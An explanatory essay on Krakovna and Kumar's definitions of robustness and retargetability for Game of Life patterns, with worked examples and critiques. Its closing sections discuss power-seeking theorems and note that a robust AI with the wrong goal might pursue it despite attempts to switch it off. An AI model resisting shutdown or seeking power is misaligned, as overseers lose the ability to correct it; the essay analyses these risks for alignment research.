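# Defining optimization in Conway's Game of Life: Krakovna and Kumar's 2021 proposal

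## The problem of defining optimization, and why the Game of Life was chosen

Conway's Game of Life is a simple mathematical world in which a grid of cells, each alive or dead, changes step by step under fixed rules. On 16 October 2021, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ramana Kumar published *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. The post defines exactly, for patterns of cells in that world, two ideas about optimization that Alex Flint described informally in his essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Robustness is, roughly, how much disturbance a system can absorb and still reach the same outcome. Retargetability is how small a change is enough to direct the system toward a different outcome.

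Krakovna and Kumar are motivated by AI risk. They regard agency, the capacity to pursue goals, as a core source of danger from AI systems, especially in a world with only one or a few most-capable systems. They argue that trying competently to bring something about works better than trying badly or not trying, so the goals of the most competent systems are the most likely to be achieved. If those goals conflict with ours, ours will not be met. Understanding agency better should make it easier to avoid building such a system by mistake, and to correct course if someone does.

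"Agency", "optimization" and "goal-directed" have no agreed technical definitions. Researchers in this field use "deconfusion" to mean work that aims to replace a vague concept with one clear enough to reason about. In their approach to deconfusion, Krakovna and Kumar pick a concept that seems important, propose a definition, and test it on small examples. They hope that some examples will be simple enough to understand fully but still have the essential features of real cases.

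### Agents inside their environment

Most practical work on AI avoids one large source of confusion by keeping the agent separate from its environment, with defined inputs and outputs. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the environment supplies observations and the agent returns actions, and nothing else passes between them. This fixed separation is called a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. It makes some questions easy to answer. For example, if the agent is a rule that turns observations into actions, a researcher can find out how it would behave elsewhere by connecting the same rule to a different environment.

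Real agents, by contrast, are part of their environment. They are made of the same matter as everything else, and the world can alter them. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) is an informal survey of the problems this creates. The environment is no longer a function that takes the agent's action and returns a result. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world it models. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and can work against each other.

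Krakovna and Kumar focus on embedded agents because they do not expect anyone can enforce a Cartesian boundary on highly capable systems in general domains. The clearest example is an agent that emerges unexpectedly inside a larger system, because nobody designed an interface between that agent and the world that could be enforced.

Determinism makes the problem worse because the present state of the world fixes every later state, and without a boundary, "the agent" is only a name for some region of that world. The question "What would this agent do in a different context?" then has no answer, and arguably no meaning, until someone specifies which parts of the world count as the agent, what happens to its old surroundings, and what replaces them. Krakovna and Kumar define an explicit operation for placing one pattern of cells into another, which at least gives the question a definite meaning.

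### Flint's optimizing systems

Flint began with a different question: what does a computer program that solves an optimization problem have in common with a team of people building a house? He treats the optimizer and the object being optimized as one closed physical system, rather than separating them, and asks how that system behaves. An *optimizing system* is one that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues toward the same targets despite perturbations. The builders and the house form such a system, because if a wall is knocked down, the builders put it back up.

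His neatest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x = 1 and minimizes (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of that function is 4x(x² − 2). On each pass, the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x, and it stops when the slope is almost zero. If someone used a debugger to overwrite a variable in a running program, most programs would crash or give a wrong answer, but this one corrects x from its new value and, given time, prints the same digits as before.

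The basin is smaller than Flint claims; he includes every number the variable can hold. If x is overwritten with −1, the program settles on minus the square root of two. If it is overwritten with 0, the slope is exactly zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. If it is overwritten with a number above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the value diverges to infinity. These exceptions don't undermine the general idea, since Flint himself insists that every basin has a boundary. But they show how easy it is to misjudge a basin by eye, even in a program of a few lines.

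A ball in a valley is the simplest physical case. It ends at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if it is shoved while rolling, but not if it is changed into a cube. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with much more. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, for example, the robot can carry the ball over. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree. The robot also brings new weaknesses, because a single flipped bit in its memory might disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling downhill.

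Flint proposes three measures for comparing such systems:

- **Robustness** covers the number of dimensions along which one can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how large a disturbance it can take along each.
- **Duality** is the extent to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that undergoes it. A robot moving a vase splits cleanly in two. A tree, which grows toward its full size even after someone cuts it off at the trunk, does not.
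- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Flip a sign in the robot's code and it may carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No comparable tweak exists for the ball alone. The tree falls in between, since a new leaf shape would mean editing the genes in all of its cells at once.

Krakovna and Kumar use the first and third. They found duality hard to tell apart from retargetability and left it aside.

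### Bottle caps, satellites and where to draw the basin

Flint was responding to earlier attempts to define optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had defined it by its results: part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would be very unlikely to arise spontaneously. Flint points out that this definition assumes the agent and the world are already separated, and that it applies to the finished state. His own definition starts from the whole system, and the test is whether the system returns to its course after a disturbance.

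Daniel Filan had objected that some definitions of optimization would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of those possible without the cap. Flint replies that the system starts with the water inside and stays there, so it never moves from a larger basin of states to a smaller target set. If a molecule is taken out, it has no tendency to return. Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person would earn nothing without it. Flint considers the person together with the economy to be an optimizing system, but he declines to say whether the liver is the part "doing" the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

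A satellite fails his test for another reason. If something nudges it, it moves into a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one.

These verdicts depend on the choice of basin and target. A commenter on the essay passed on a critique from a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, who objected that Flint gives no criterion for how large either set should be. The colleague imagines a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but never out, so that all the water in the room eventually ends up in the bottle. This is not an optimizing system if the basin contains only the states with the water already inside, as in Flint's analysis, but it becomes one if the basin is expanded to include the whole room, even though the molecules move the same way in both cases.

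The colleague comes close to giving a decent reply to that half of the complaint, which is to define the basin as every starting state that does lead to the target. The special cap then passes and an ordinary cap still fails. The target is harder to define. Atmospheric drag brings satellites down from a wide range of orbits, so if the target is "scorched wreckage on the ground", a satellite is an optimizing system much like a ball in a valley. It is also unclear how small a target must be. Flint says that the universe drifting toward maximum disorder is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all possible states are already close to maximum disorder. The colleague concludes the opposite, that a system looks like a strong optimizer if it gets nearly everything into its target set.

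Another commenter credited Kumar with asking whether a galaxy becomes an optimizing system when someone adds a big black hole to its center, with an even bigger black hole as the target. Flint agreed that it does, and conceded that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

That concession bears on the main reservation in a long review beneath the essay. The reviewer first argues that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin when pushed will reach the target by definition. Without those words, the definition describes an attractor, a standard notion in dynamical systems theory that Flint acknowledges is close to his own. The reviewer's larger objection is that the definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them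 it is in. A theory of "optimization risk" that ignores this has to cover pandemics and runaway global warming alongside AI, though these need quite different solutions. Flint himself treats goal-directed agents as only a smaller class within optimizing systems. But the objection still applies to anyone who wants to use his concept to understand agency, as Krakovna and Kumar set out to do.

### The rules of Life and the table of analogies

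The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* describes it as a zero-player game, since the starting state alone determines everything that follows. The board is an infinite square grid, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all cells update together, under four rules that Hashbangcode (2021), a programming site, lists as follows:

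- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours dies.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with more than three live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

Four patterns in the Game of Life matter here. A *block* is a two-by-two square of live cells, which never changes if nothing touches it. A *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An *eater* is a stationary pattern that can destroy a glider arriving on the right path and then return to its original shape. A *glider gun* stays in place and emits gliders forever. With enough such parts one can build a working computer, because Life is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

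Krakovna and Kumar chose Life because it poses the problem of embedded agency in a small space. It is deterministic, and no line on the board separates agent from environment, since both consist of live and dead cells. They judge it rich enough for goal-directed behaviour to emerge, yet simple enough for explicit definitions. Before defining anything, they match four of Flint's cases to patterns in Life:

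| Flint's example | Counterpart in Life | Optimizing system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | No | It stays as it is, but brings about nothing more specific than its own existence |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider | No | A collision can redirect it, and it does not recover its old path |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Yes | From various starting states, the board ends up with the eater alone on it |
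| Ball in a valley with a robot | "Mobile eater" (hypothetical) | Yes | It would move around consuming other patterns, and so cope with more than a fixed eater |

The last row is a thought experiment, because nobody in the discussion produced a mobile eater. The first row is less clear-cut than it looks. A block that loses any one cell regains it at the next step, because the empty corner has exactly three live neighbours. The block therefore recovers from a perturbation, unlike Flint's bottle cap. But adding one live cell against a side of the block leaves the board empty four steps later. Krakovna agreed in the comments that a block survives the loss of a cell but not the addition of one beside it, and said that it would count as an optimizing system if it could withstand collisions as an eater does.

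Krakovna and Kumar also had to withdraw an example. They had at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system because a few stray live cells, too sparse to sustain themselves, die out and leave it empty again. But by that criterion every finite pattern is an optimizing system, which they call not very interesting in a note added to the post. For example, a lone live cell placed far from a block dies at the next step, leaving only the block. An eater that destroys a glider also ends up alone on the board, so distinguishing it from the block requires specifying which disturbances count and what the target is.

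## Robustness: placing a pattern in many surroundings

Saying that an eater copes with disturbance means comparing its history on one board with its history on other boards that contain the same eater but differ elsewhere. Krakovna and Kumar's definition of robustness makes this comparison explicit, and much of the definition specifies what "the same eater on a different board" means.

### Agents, contexts and masks

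A *pattern* is a complete state of the board. Formally, it is a function that takes a pair of whole numbers (i, j) and returns true if the cell at that position is alive and false if it is dead. An agent is a pattern with finitely many live cells. Its environment, called the *context*, is also a pattern.

Two complete boards cannot both fill one grid, so something has to settle which of them supplies each cell. That is the job of the *mask* m, a third pattern. Placing agent p in context c is called *instantiation*:

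c_m(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise.

The mask works like a hole in the context, cut to fit the agent. By default it covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one of them:

pad(p)(i, j) is true if p(i + x, j + y) is true for some x and y in {−1, 0, 1}.

For a block, the default mask is a four-by-four square with the block in the middle. Placing the block erases anything the context had inside that square, which can damage the context. For example, if a second block in the context overlaps the edge of the square, half of that block may disappear.

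Edouard Harris, in *All of Edouard Harris's Comments + Replies*, asked whether the mask would follow a moving agent such as a glider. Kumar answered that the mask applies only at the moment the agent is instantiated. After that, the board is an ordinary one, and finding the agent on it again would take some kind of reverse operation, which Kumar had not worked out. So the definition of robustness doesn't depend on where the agent is at step 100, or on whether it still exists. If the agent is meant to survive, the target has to include its survival.

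### Achieving, fixing and robustness

A *run* is the sequence of boards that the rules produce from a starting board. A *property* is any set of boards, and represents the target. A run *achieves* a property if it reaches a board in the set, and *fixes* the property if every board from some step on is in the set. For example, a blinker is a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical, so its run achieves "three cells in a horizontal row" but does not fix it.

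A pattern p is *robust* for property P within a set of contexts C if the run starting from c(p) achieves P for every c in C.

Krakovna and Kumar could have required the run to fix P. They note that the two versions agree whenever P is stable, meaning that no board in P ever leads to a board outside it, and that one can make any property stable by adding all the boards its members lead to. Suppose, though, that the context contains a glider gun firing at an eater forever, and the target is "the eater is intact in its place, whatever else is on the board". The run achieves this target at step zero, before the eater has done anything, but never fixes it, because the eater briefly loses its shape each time it absorbs a glider. Making the property stable doesn't help, since some boards with an intact eater also contain something that will later destroy it, so the enlarged target would include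 boards with no eater at all. Requiring the eater to keep coming back takes another condition, which is that after every step, the run enters the property again at some later step.

Deadlines are also awkward to express. In an exchange with Alex Altair in *All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*, Abram Demski complained that Flint's definition suits a continuing goal such as "be president" better than "become president in 2030". "Achieve" does cover one-off events, but a board doesn't record the step number, so a property cannot include a deadline such as "by step 1,000" unless the board happens to contain a clock.

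The *basin of attraction* of p for P is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. This set always exists because each context passes or fails on its own, and the basin is all the contexts that pass. Flint's critic at Johns Hopkins had come close to giving this remedy. The basin can still be hard to find, because Life can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a run will achieve a property.

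The *minimal property* is the smallest property P for which p is robust within C, with C held fixed. Krakovna and Kumar connect it to a behavioural objective, a goal that a system appears to pursue, judging by what it does in a range of situations. Every property for which p is robust within C is a candidate objective, and the minimal ones are the simplest. However, "smallest" requires a measure of size, and they do not settle on one.

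### Disturbances from inside the world

Krakovna and Kumar put all the variation into the starting board. To make something hit the agent after k steps, they choose a context with a glider already on course to hit it then. They call this an *embedded perturbation*. Its advantage is that the disturbance follows the same rules as everything else, whereas in Flint's example someone intervenes from outside, partway through a run, by overwriting a variable with a debugger.

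Harris liked this and thought outside interventions are not fundamentally different, since one can always enlarge the world to include the experimenter. Kumar replied that there are probably outside interventions that no embedded perturbation can represent.

A block is enough to prove Kumar right. Each of its four cells has three live neighbours, and all eight neighbours of each cell lie inside the default mask, so all four cells are alive at step one whatever the context. An experimenter who deleted one of them at step one would create a board that no context can produce. Some boards, known as Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor at all, so the rules can never produce them, though an experimenter could create one at any step. Harris's enlarged world could include such an experimenter, but it would need laws beyond those of Life.

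Demski had a different worry about Flint's version, questioning whether disturbances that never occur in practice can matter for reasoning about alignment. Restricting the set C to the contexts one expects to meet partly addresses this, but the definition includes no method for choosing those contexts.

### A block and one stray cell

Suppose a block occupies the cells (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the target is "this block alone on the board", and each context contains exactly one live cell. The default mask erases a context's live cell if it touches the block, so the nearest positions that matter are the twenty cells at distance two.

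The first case is a stray cell at (3,0). The dead cells (2,0) and (2,1) each have three live neighbours, the stray and the two cells on the block's right side, so both come alive. The stray has no live neighbours and dies, leaving a solid rectangle three cells wide and two high. At the next step the two middle cells die, with five neighbours each, and new cells appear above and below them. The result is a *beehive*, a ring of six cells that never changes, so the block does not return.

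A stray cell at (3,2) does more damage. It causes one birth, at (2,1), right beside the block, and then dies. The new cell overcrowds (1,0) and (1,1), and by step five the board is empty. The mask prevents the context from starting with a live cell next to the block, but the context can still produce one indirectly.

A stray cell at (3,3) dies without affecting the block. The only cell adjacent to both is (2,2), which has two live neighbours and so stays dead. The same is true of any stray further away.

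By symmetry, these three cases cover all twenty positions. In the map below, # is the block, m is a masked cell, B is a stray that leads to a beehive, X is one that leads to an empty board, and o is harmless:

```
o X B B X o
X m m m m X
B m # # m B
B m # # m B
X m m m m X
o X B B X o
```

Eight positions give a beehive, eight give extinction and four are harmless. So among one-cell contexts, the basin of attraction includes every position except the sixteen that give a beehive or extinction. In nearly all of the included positions, the added cell is too far away to affect the pattern.

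The result depends on the target as much as on the contexts. If the target is "any board that never changes", all twenty runs succeed, because the empty board and the beehive also qualify. If the target excludes the empty board, twelve runs succeed.

Measured by number of boards, a minimal property for these twenty contexts has six members: the block, the empty board, and four beehives in different positions, one for each side the stray can come from. Because a run achieves a property by visiting it just once, any of the beehives can be swapped for the rectangle that precedes it, which gives sixteen equally small properties. If the run had to reach the property and stay in it, there would be only one. It would be implausible to call any of these the block's goal, which is a reason for caution about inferring objectives from minimal properties.

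The only damage a block repairs is the loss of a single cell, and the default mask also excludes this case because it always supplies all four cells. If the mask instead leaves one cell, such as (1,1), to an empty context, the block passes the test. Whether a block looks robust or fragile therefore depends partly on the choice of mask.

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, an earlier study in a similar spirit, classifies the possible perturbations of a glider by whether they destroy it.

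### Eaters and still lifes

Krakovna and Kumar presented the eater as the clear success, first writing that "the eater alone" is robust in any context containing only spaceships (patterns that travel) heading in its direction. Altair pointed out that this claim is much too strong, because an eater copes with gliders, not with all spaceships, and only with gliders on a particular diagonal. Altair wasn't sure whether the glider's phase (which of its four shapes it starts in) also matters. It doesn't matter for a given lane, because the eater stays still while it waits and every glider on that lane passes through the same shapes in the same places. If several gliders arrive, they must also be far enough apart for the eater to recover between them.

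Altair also pointed out that the post had defined the eater's basin too narrowly. It had included only the same set of spaceship contexts, on the ground that nothing else gets consumed. But many patterns die out by themselves, and a context containing one of them far enough from the eater also ends with the eater alone. Krakovna thanked Altair and corrected the post.

A *still life*, a pattern that never changes on an otherwise empty board, can change when another still life is close to it. For example, a second block can be added beside the same block, on x = 3 to 4 and y = 1 to 2, leaving one empty column between them. The dead cell (2,0) then has three live neighbours, two in the old block and one in the new, so it comes alive, and so does (2,2). These new cells disrupt both blocks. If the second block is one cell lower, so that the two line up, the cells between them have either two or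 four live neighbours and nothing changes. A gap of two empty cells always prevents interference, because then no cell touches both patterns. The default mask guarantees a gap of only one, so a claim about still lifes needs its own spacing condition.

### The trouble with empty space

The contexts in which a block survives a distant stray cell point to a more serious problem, the one that made Krakovna and Kumar withdraw the empty board as an example. Before they did so, Harris had objected that "death" might be too large a target, and Kumar had replied that they had a single target state in mind, the empty board, and a larger basin of boards with no group of more than three live cells. (Even that is slightly off, since a row of three is a blinker and never dies.)

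Under these definitions, every finite pattern would qualify as optimizing, as would the empty board. For any finite pattern p, let C be the set of all contexts made of isolated live cells, with at least two empty cells between any two of them and between each of them and p. The isolated cells all die at step one and cause no births, so the board at step one is what p would have become by itself. Pattern p is therefore robust within C, an infinite set of contexts, for a target of one board. Formally, this is about as strong as optimization gets, even though p did nothing to remove the isolated cells.

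Harris was content to let every finite pattern count, and suggested that the missing idea is independence. Suppose two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide. The universe as a whole reliably reaches a state in which they have crashed, whatever people on Earth do, but Earth and the planets are separate systems that have had no time to affect each other. Likewise, an eater and a distant lone cell are two independent optimizing systems, and their union is an uninteresting one because neither contributes to what the other does. This diagnosis seems right, but a definition would still have to specify when a run splits into independent parts and how to treat parts that touch without making any difference, like the block and the stray at (3,3).

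Another possible repair is to compare each run with one without the agent. The second run has the same context and mask, but dead cells fill the hole. The target in both runs is "everything outside the hole is dead". Isolated live cells die with or without a block, so the block gets no credit for them. An eater does get credit for stopping a glider that would otherwise fly on forever. A run must count as reaching the target only if it stays there, because a glider crossing the empty hole might be entirely inside it for a moment.

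This handles the problem cases, but it doesn't usefully measure self-preservation. An empty hole will hardly ever produce an eater, so the eater is bound to do better in the comparison. The empty hole is also an arbitrary choice, since one could just as well put a block there. Altair and Demski discussed a similar difficulty with the baseline in Yudkowsky's measure of optimization. Demski doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't already rely on some way of detecting the agent in order to remove it. In Life, the mask can remove the agent only because a person has already decided which cells are the agent.

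### Measuring the size of a target

Robustness alone is either present or absent, and every pattern has it if the target is the set of all boards. Krakovna and Kumar therefore treat optimization as a matter of degree, so that a system looks more like an optimizer as C gets larger and P gets smaller. Flint also relies on size in *All of Alex Flint's Comments + Replies*, where he says that a bomb is not an optimizing system because its target is not small compared with its basin, but that an AI that systematically takes things apart would be one. Whether something counts as an optimizer thus depends on how one measures size, and each candidate measure has a problem.

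**Counting boards** worked for the block above, but it ignores what is on the boards and doesn't usefully compare infinite sets. For example, the set of boards containing one block and nothing else is the same size as the set of all boards with finitely many live cells, since both are countably infinite.

Averaging over the boards, by number of live cells or by the smallest rectangle that contains them, takes account of their contents, but it can give a looser target a better score. The usual eater has seven live cells, so the target "the eater alone" has size 7. If the target also includes the empty board, the average falls to 3.5.

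Krakovna and Kumar think Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies the property, may come closer to what they need. Levin complexity also takes the program's running time into account. Both favour simple goals over convoluted ones, which is attractive if the aim is to guess a system's goal. But a simple property need not be restrictive. A program that accepts every board is about as short as a program can be, so the set of all boards would be the minimal property of nearly everything.

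A reader proposed a similar measure, the smallest number of live cells from which the board will eventually grow into the pattern. The reader admitted that it does not work for infinite contexts.

Harris suggested **entropy**. In statistical physics, a set of states is called a *macrostate*, and if all boards are equally likely, its entropy is the logarithm of the number of states in it. A ten-by-ten board has 2^100 possible states, so the set of all of them has an entropy of 100 bits. A lone block can sit in 81 positions, so "one block somewhere" has an entropy of about 6.3 bits, and any single board has zero. Kumar thought the terminology worth exploring. Entropy gives a sensible scale on a finite board, but it still only counts boards, regardless of what they contain, and on Life's infinite grid the count is usually infinite.

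Krakovna and Kumar chose none of these because they had not found one that was clearly correct. Some comparisons need no measure, since a pattern that reaches the same target in all the same contexts and a few more is more robust. But this rarely settles which of two different patterns is more robust. Oscar Cunningham, in *All of Oscar_Cunningham's Comments + Replies*, mentions Eater 2, which can absorb gliders on four adjacent lanes. It looks more robust than the ordinary eater, which handles only one lane, but the two have different targets, "Eater 2 alone" and "the ordinary eater alone", and neither set contains the other.

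## Retargetability, and whether it conflicts with robustness

Robustness concerns one pattern and one target, whereas retargetability concerns how much someone would have to alter the pattern to make it reach a different target. Krakovna and Kumar's version starts from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Krakovna and Kumar take this to suggest that a system's ability to achieve goals is separate from the particular goal it has. A robot that stores its goal in a few memory registers has this separation, but a ball in a valley doesn't, because the slope that moves the ball also determines where it stops.

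Systems like the robot should score high on both retargetability and duality, which Krakovna and Kumar set aside because they found it too hard to distinguish from retargetability. But a system can have high duality and low retargetability. For example, a thermostat with its dial welded in place is clearly separate from the room it heats, but is hard to set to a new temperature.

### The definition

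A pattern p is *retargetable* for a set of goals G if:

- there is a context set C such that,
- for every property Pᵢ in G,
- there is a pattern pᵢ, a small change from p, that is robust for Pᵢ within C.

The order matters because putting C first means the same contexts have to serve for every goal. If each goal could have its own C, the pattern would often need no change at all. For example, if the pattern is a block and the goal is a glider in the northeast, one could choose contexts in which a glider is already flying northeast.

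Pattern p itself doesn't have to be robust for anything. Flint's *The ground of optimization* is stricter, requiring the altered system to be as robust as the original.

Krakovna and Kumar treat retargetability as a matter of degree. A pattern is more retargetable if G is larger or its goals are more interesting, if the changes are smaller, and if C is larger. They suggest measuring the size of a change by the number of cells that differ, the area that contains them, or the Kolmogorov complexity of the change.

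### Turning a gun and rewriting a tape

Their first example is a glider gun with four goals, one for each quadrant of the board. For each goal, they rotate the gun until it fires into that quadrant. C consists of still lifes that overlap neither the gun nor its firing path in any of the four rotations. All four paths have to be clear, although a single run uses only one, because the goals share C.

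The rotation is small by the complexity measure, since "rotate it 90 degrees clockwise" describes it completely, but not by the number of cells it changes. The first known gun has 36 live cells in a box 36 cells wide and 9 high, according to *Gosper glider gun*, an entry in LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of Life patterns. Rotating it kills up to 36 cells and brings up to 36 others to life, over an area of about 36 by 36. If that many changes were allowed, someone could also erase the gun and draw almost any other 36-cell pattern in its place.

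The complexity measure has the opposite fault: it lets in too much. Life's rules are the same in every position and orientation, so any pattern that has an effect in one direction will have the same effect in another when rotated. The gun's four goals come from the symmetry of the grid, and a lone glider could reach the same quadrants. Even Flint's ball would pass, because "move the whole valley a mile east" is also a short description. Flint avoids this by requiring the change to be microscopic.

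The second example is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each input x has a goal Pₓ, such as the machine having written the answer it computes from x. Putting x on the tape retargets the machine to Pₓ. C is the set of still-life contexts that don't overlap the machine.

Krakovna and Kumar count this as a small change by all three measures, and the machines that people have built in Life support this for short inputs. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes one from 2000 whose tape is two stacks, with room for three gliders in each stack cell. A glider has five live cells, so a new symbol changes at most 15 cells. Paul Rendell's extended version from 2011 has 692,013 live cells, according to LifeWiki's *Fully universal Turing machine*. But inputs can be any length. At 15 cells a symbol, an input of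 50,000 symbols could change more cells than the 2011 machine contains, and most long inputs have no short description either. The change is therefore small only if G excludes goals with long inputs.

Rendell's extended machine would also need a stricter C. Two convoys of moving patterns continually build new tape for it, so a still life that doesn't overlap the machine at the start could be in their way later.

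Neither the gun nor the Turing machine seems to pursue a goal. Krakovna and Kumar rely on robustness to supply the goal-directed part of the concept, but every context in these examples is inert and out of the way. The gun does what it would do on an empty board, and if someone puts an eater in its firing path, it keeps firing into the eater forever. The Turing machine might be computing something clever, but nothing in it responds to the rest of the board, and giving it a new input is like typing a different sum into a calculator.

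Flint's square-root program is a better example. Changing the 2 in its objective to a 3 makes it converge on the square root of three, and it still recovers if someone overwrites its current guess x with another moderate positive number.

### How little the definition requires

Taken literally, the definition makes every pattern retargetable for every set of goals. It requires only that some set of contexts C exist, and C can be empty, which leaves no contexts to check. Requiring at least one context hardly helps. Suppose each of the gun's goals is that there is a glider in a given quadrant. On a board that already has a glider flying outward in each quadrant, a block in the middle meets all four goals without any change.

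Krakovna and Kumar's degrees deal with these two cases, since a tiny C counts for little. They don't deal with an empty pattern whose goals are "there is a block at X" for every position X on the board. The change for each goal is to draw the block, which takes four cells. The default mask clears a space around the block, so the goal is true at step zero in every context. The empty pattern therefore has infinitely many goals, a four-cell change and the largest possible C. If we measure the change in cells, the empty pattern beats the glider gun on all three counts. If the run has to fix the goal, C shrinks to contexts that don't disturb the block, but the gun's contexts are no more demanding than that.

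The edit builds all of pᵢ, and p contributes nothing. One repair would be to compare the size of the edit with the size of the edit needed to build pᵢ on an empty board, and to count only the reduction that comes from starting with p. The empty pattern gives no reduction, while a Turing machine with a short input gives a reduction of hundreds of thousands of cells. For the gun, the result depends on how the size of an edit is measured. Describing the edit as a rotation is much shorter than describing the rotated gun from scratch, but the rotation can change 72 cells, whereas drawing the rotated gun on an empty board changes only 36.

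### Does retargetability cost robustness?

Krakovna and Kumar suggest that retargetability and robustness may conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, a context may make that change through an embedded perturbation. They point out that the Turing machine can be retargeted by changing its input, but is not robust to contexts that change its input. They don't take the argument further, and applying their definitions to it gives a more limited result.

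Suppose p is robust for P₁, and p₂, which differs slightly from p, is robust for P₂. Take a context containing gliders that turn p into p₂ at step k, and suppose p₂ is robust to everything else on the board at that step. The run must then reach P₂.

The run may also reach P₁, because robustness only requires it to *achieve* its target, meaning to enter it once. Suppose the Turing machine writes its first answer, and gliders then rewrite its input and restart it. The run achieves P₁ and later P₂. If the gliders arrive earlier, the first answer may never appear, and p fails for P₁ in that context. A context that retargets a pattern can therefore destroy its robustness, but does not always do so.

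If the run has to *fix* its target, retargetability and robustness do conflict when P₁ and P₂ have no boards in common, because a run that stays in P₂ forever cannot also stay in P₁. But if the two properties overlap, the conflict may disappear again. Suppose each of the gun's goals is again that there is a glider in a given quadrant, and something turns the gun partway through the run. The gliders it has already fired keep flying through the first quadrant forever, so both goals stay true.

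Even when the goals are disjoint and the run must fix them, C only has to leave out the contexts that retarget p. C does leave them out in the Turing machine example, because a still life that stays clear of the machine can't write on its tape. The machine is robust and retargetable within the same C.

How much robustness the pattern loses therefore depends on how many contexts would retarget it, and a designer could try to keep that number small. For example, a machine might take on a new goal only when gliders and gaps arrive in one exact order, in 40 evenly spaced slots along a single lane. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and only one retargets the machine. If it can absorb all the others (a demanding condition in Life), it keeps its original goal in nearly all of these contexts. Gliders arriving by chance are then very unlikely to retarget it, but someone who knows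 the code could do so deliberately.

Some retargeting changes may not reduce robustness. The definition of retargetability allows any small edit to the starting board, whereas a context can act only through Life's rules. For example, no context can delete one cell of a block at step one. A pattern's goal might likewise depend on cells that no context can alter, in which case a designer could retarget the pattern but no context could.

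Flint's examples also count against a general trade-off. Adding a robot to the valley makes the system both more robust and more retargetable than the ball alone. The square-root program has both properties too, but in different places, since overwriting x usually leaves the answer unchanged while overwriting the 2 changes it. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint notes that a system with a clear split between the optimizer and the thing it optimizes may withstand disturbances to that thing but be brittle to disturbances of the optimizer. A more modest conjecture is that a retargetable pattern is fragile wherever it stores its goal, if something in its surroundings can reach that place.

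### Another sense of "retargetable"

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) apply the same word to a procedure that makes decisions or trains AI systems, rather than to a physical pattern. The procedure takes a parameter, such as a utility function, which scores every outcome. In the simplest version, the procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement of the parameter turns every preference for the first set into a preference for the second. The definition doesn't require the rearrangement to be small or the procedure to withstand a set of contexts. Even picking an outcome at random counts if the second set is larger.

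Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and death gets the highest score in only two. An agent that maximizes its score therefore stays alive under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this counting argument and conclude that, for most parameter settings, retargetable procedures favour keeping options open, which they regard as seeking power. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because if a method never gets an agent out of the first room of a video game, no reward can redirect the agent to a goal outside that room.

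Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall well short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad also criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues for assuming almost nothing about the designers, who will choose a reward function with some judgment rather than at random. That criticism also applies to Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 result, and they say that they have not proved that anyone will build power-seeking agents.

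### Which matters more for alignment

Krakovna and Kumar leave open whether robustness or retargetability matters more for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

One argument for robustness is that a system that is easily knocked off course will do limited harm, whatever its target. For example, a single eater is enough to stop a gun. A very robust system with the wrong target will reach it despite obstacles, possibly including attempts to switch it off. This fits Krakovna and Kumar's worry about highly competent systems.

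The argument for retargetability is that people may well get the goal wrong the first time. If a small change can give the system a new target, they can correct the mistake without rebuilding the system. *The ground of optimization* describes such changes as a way to navigate between basins of attraction. But retargetability is also a hazard, because a software error or an intruder can flip the sign in the robot's code as easily as an engineer can.

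Robustness seems more basic than retargetability, if only because Krakovna and Kumar define retargetability in terms of it. For alignment, though, the most useful system would probably keep its goal against everything except a legitimate correction, like the machine with the 40-slot code. Their definitions can describe such a machine but cannot express "legitimate", because an operator's correction and an attacker's are both gliders arriving from the context.

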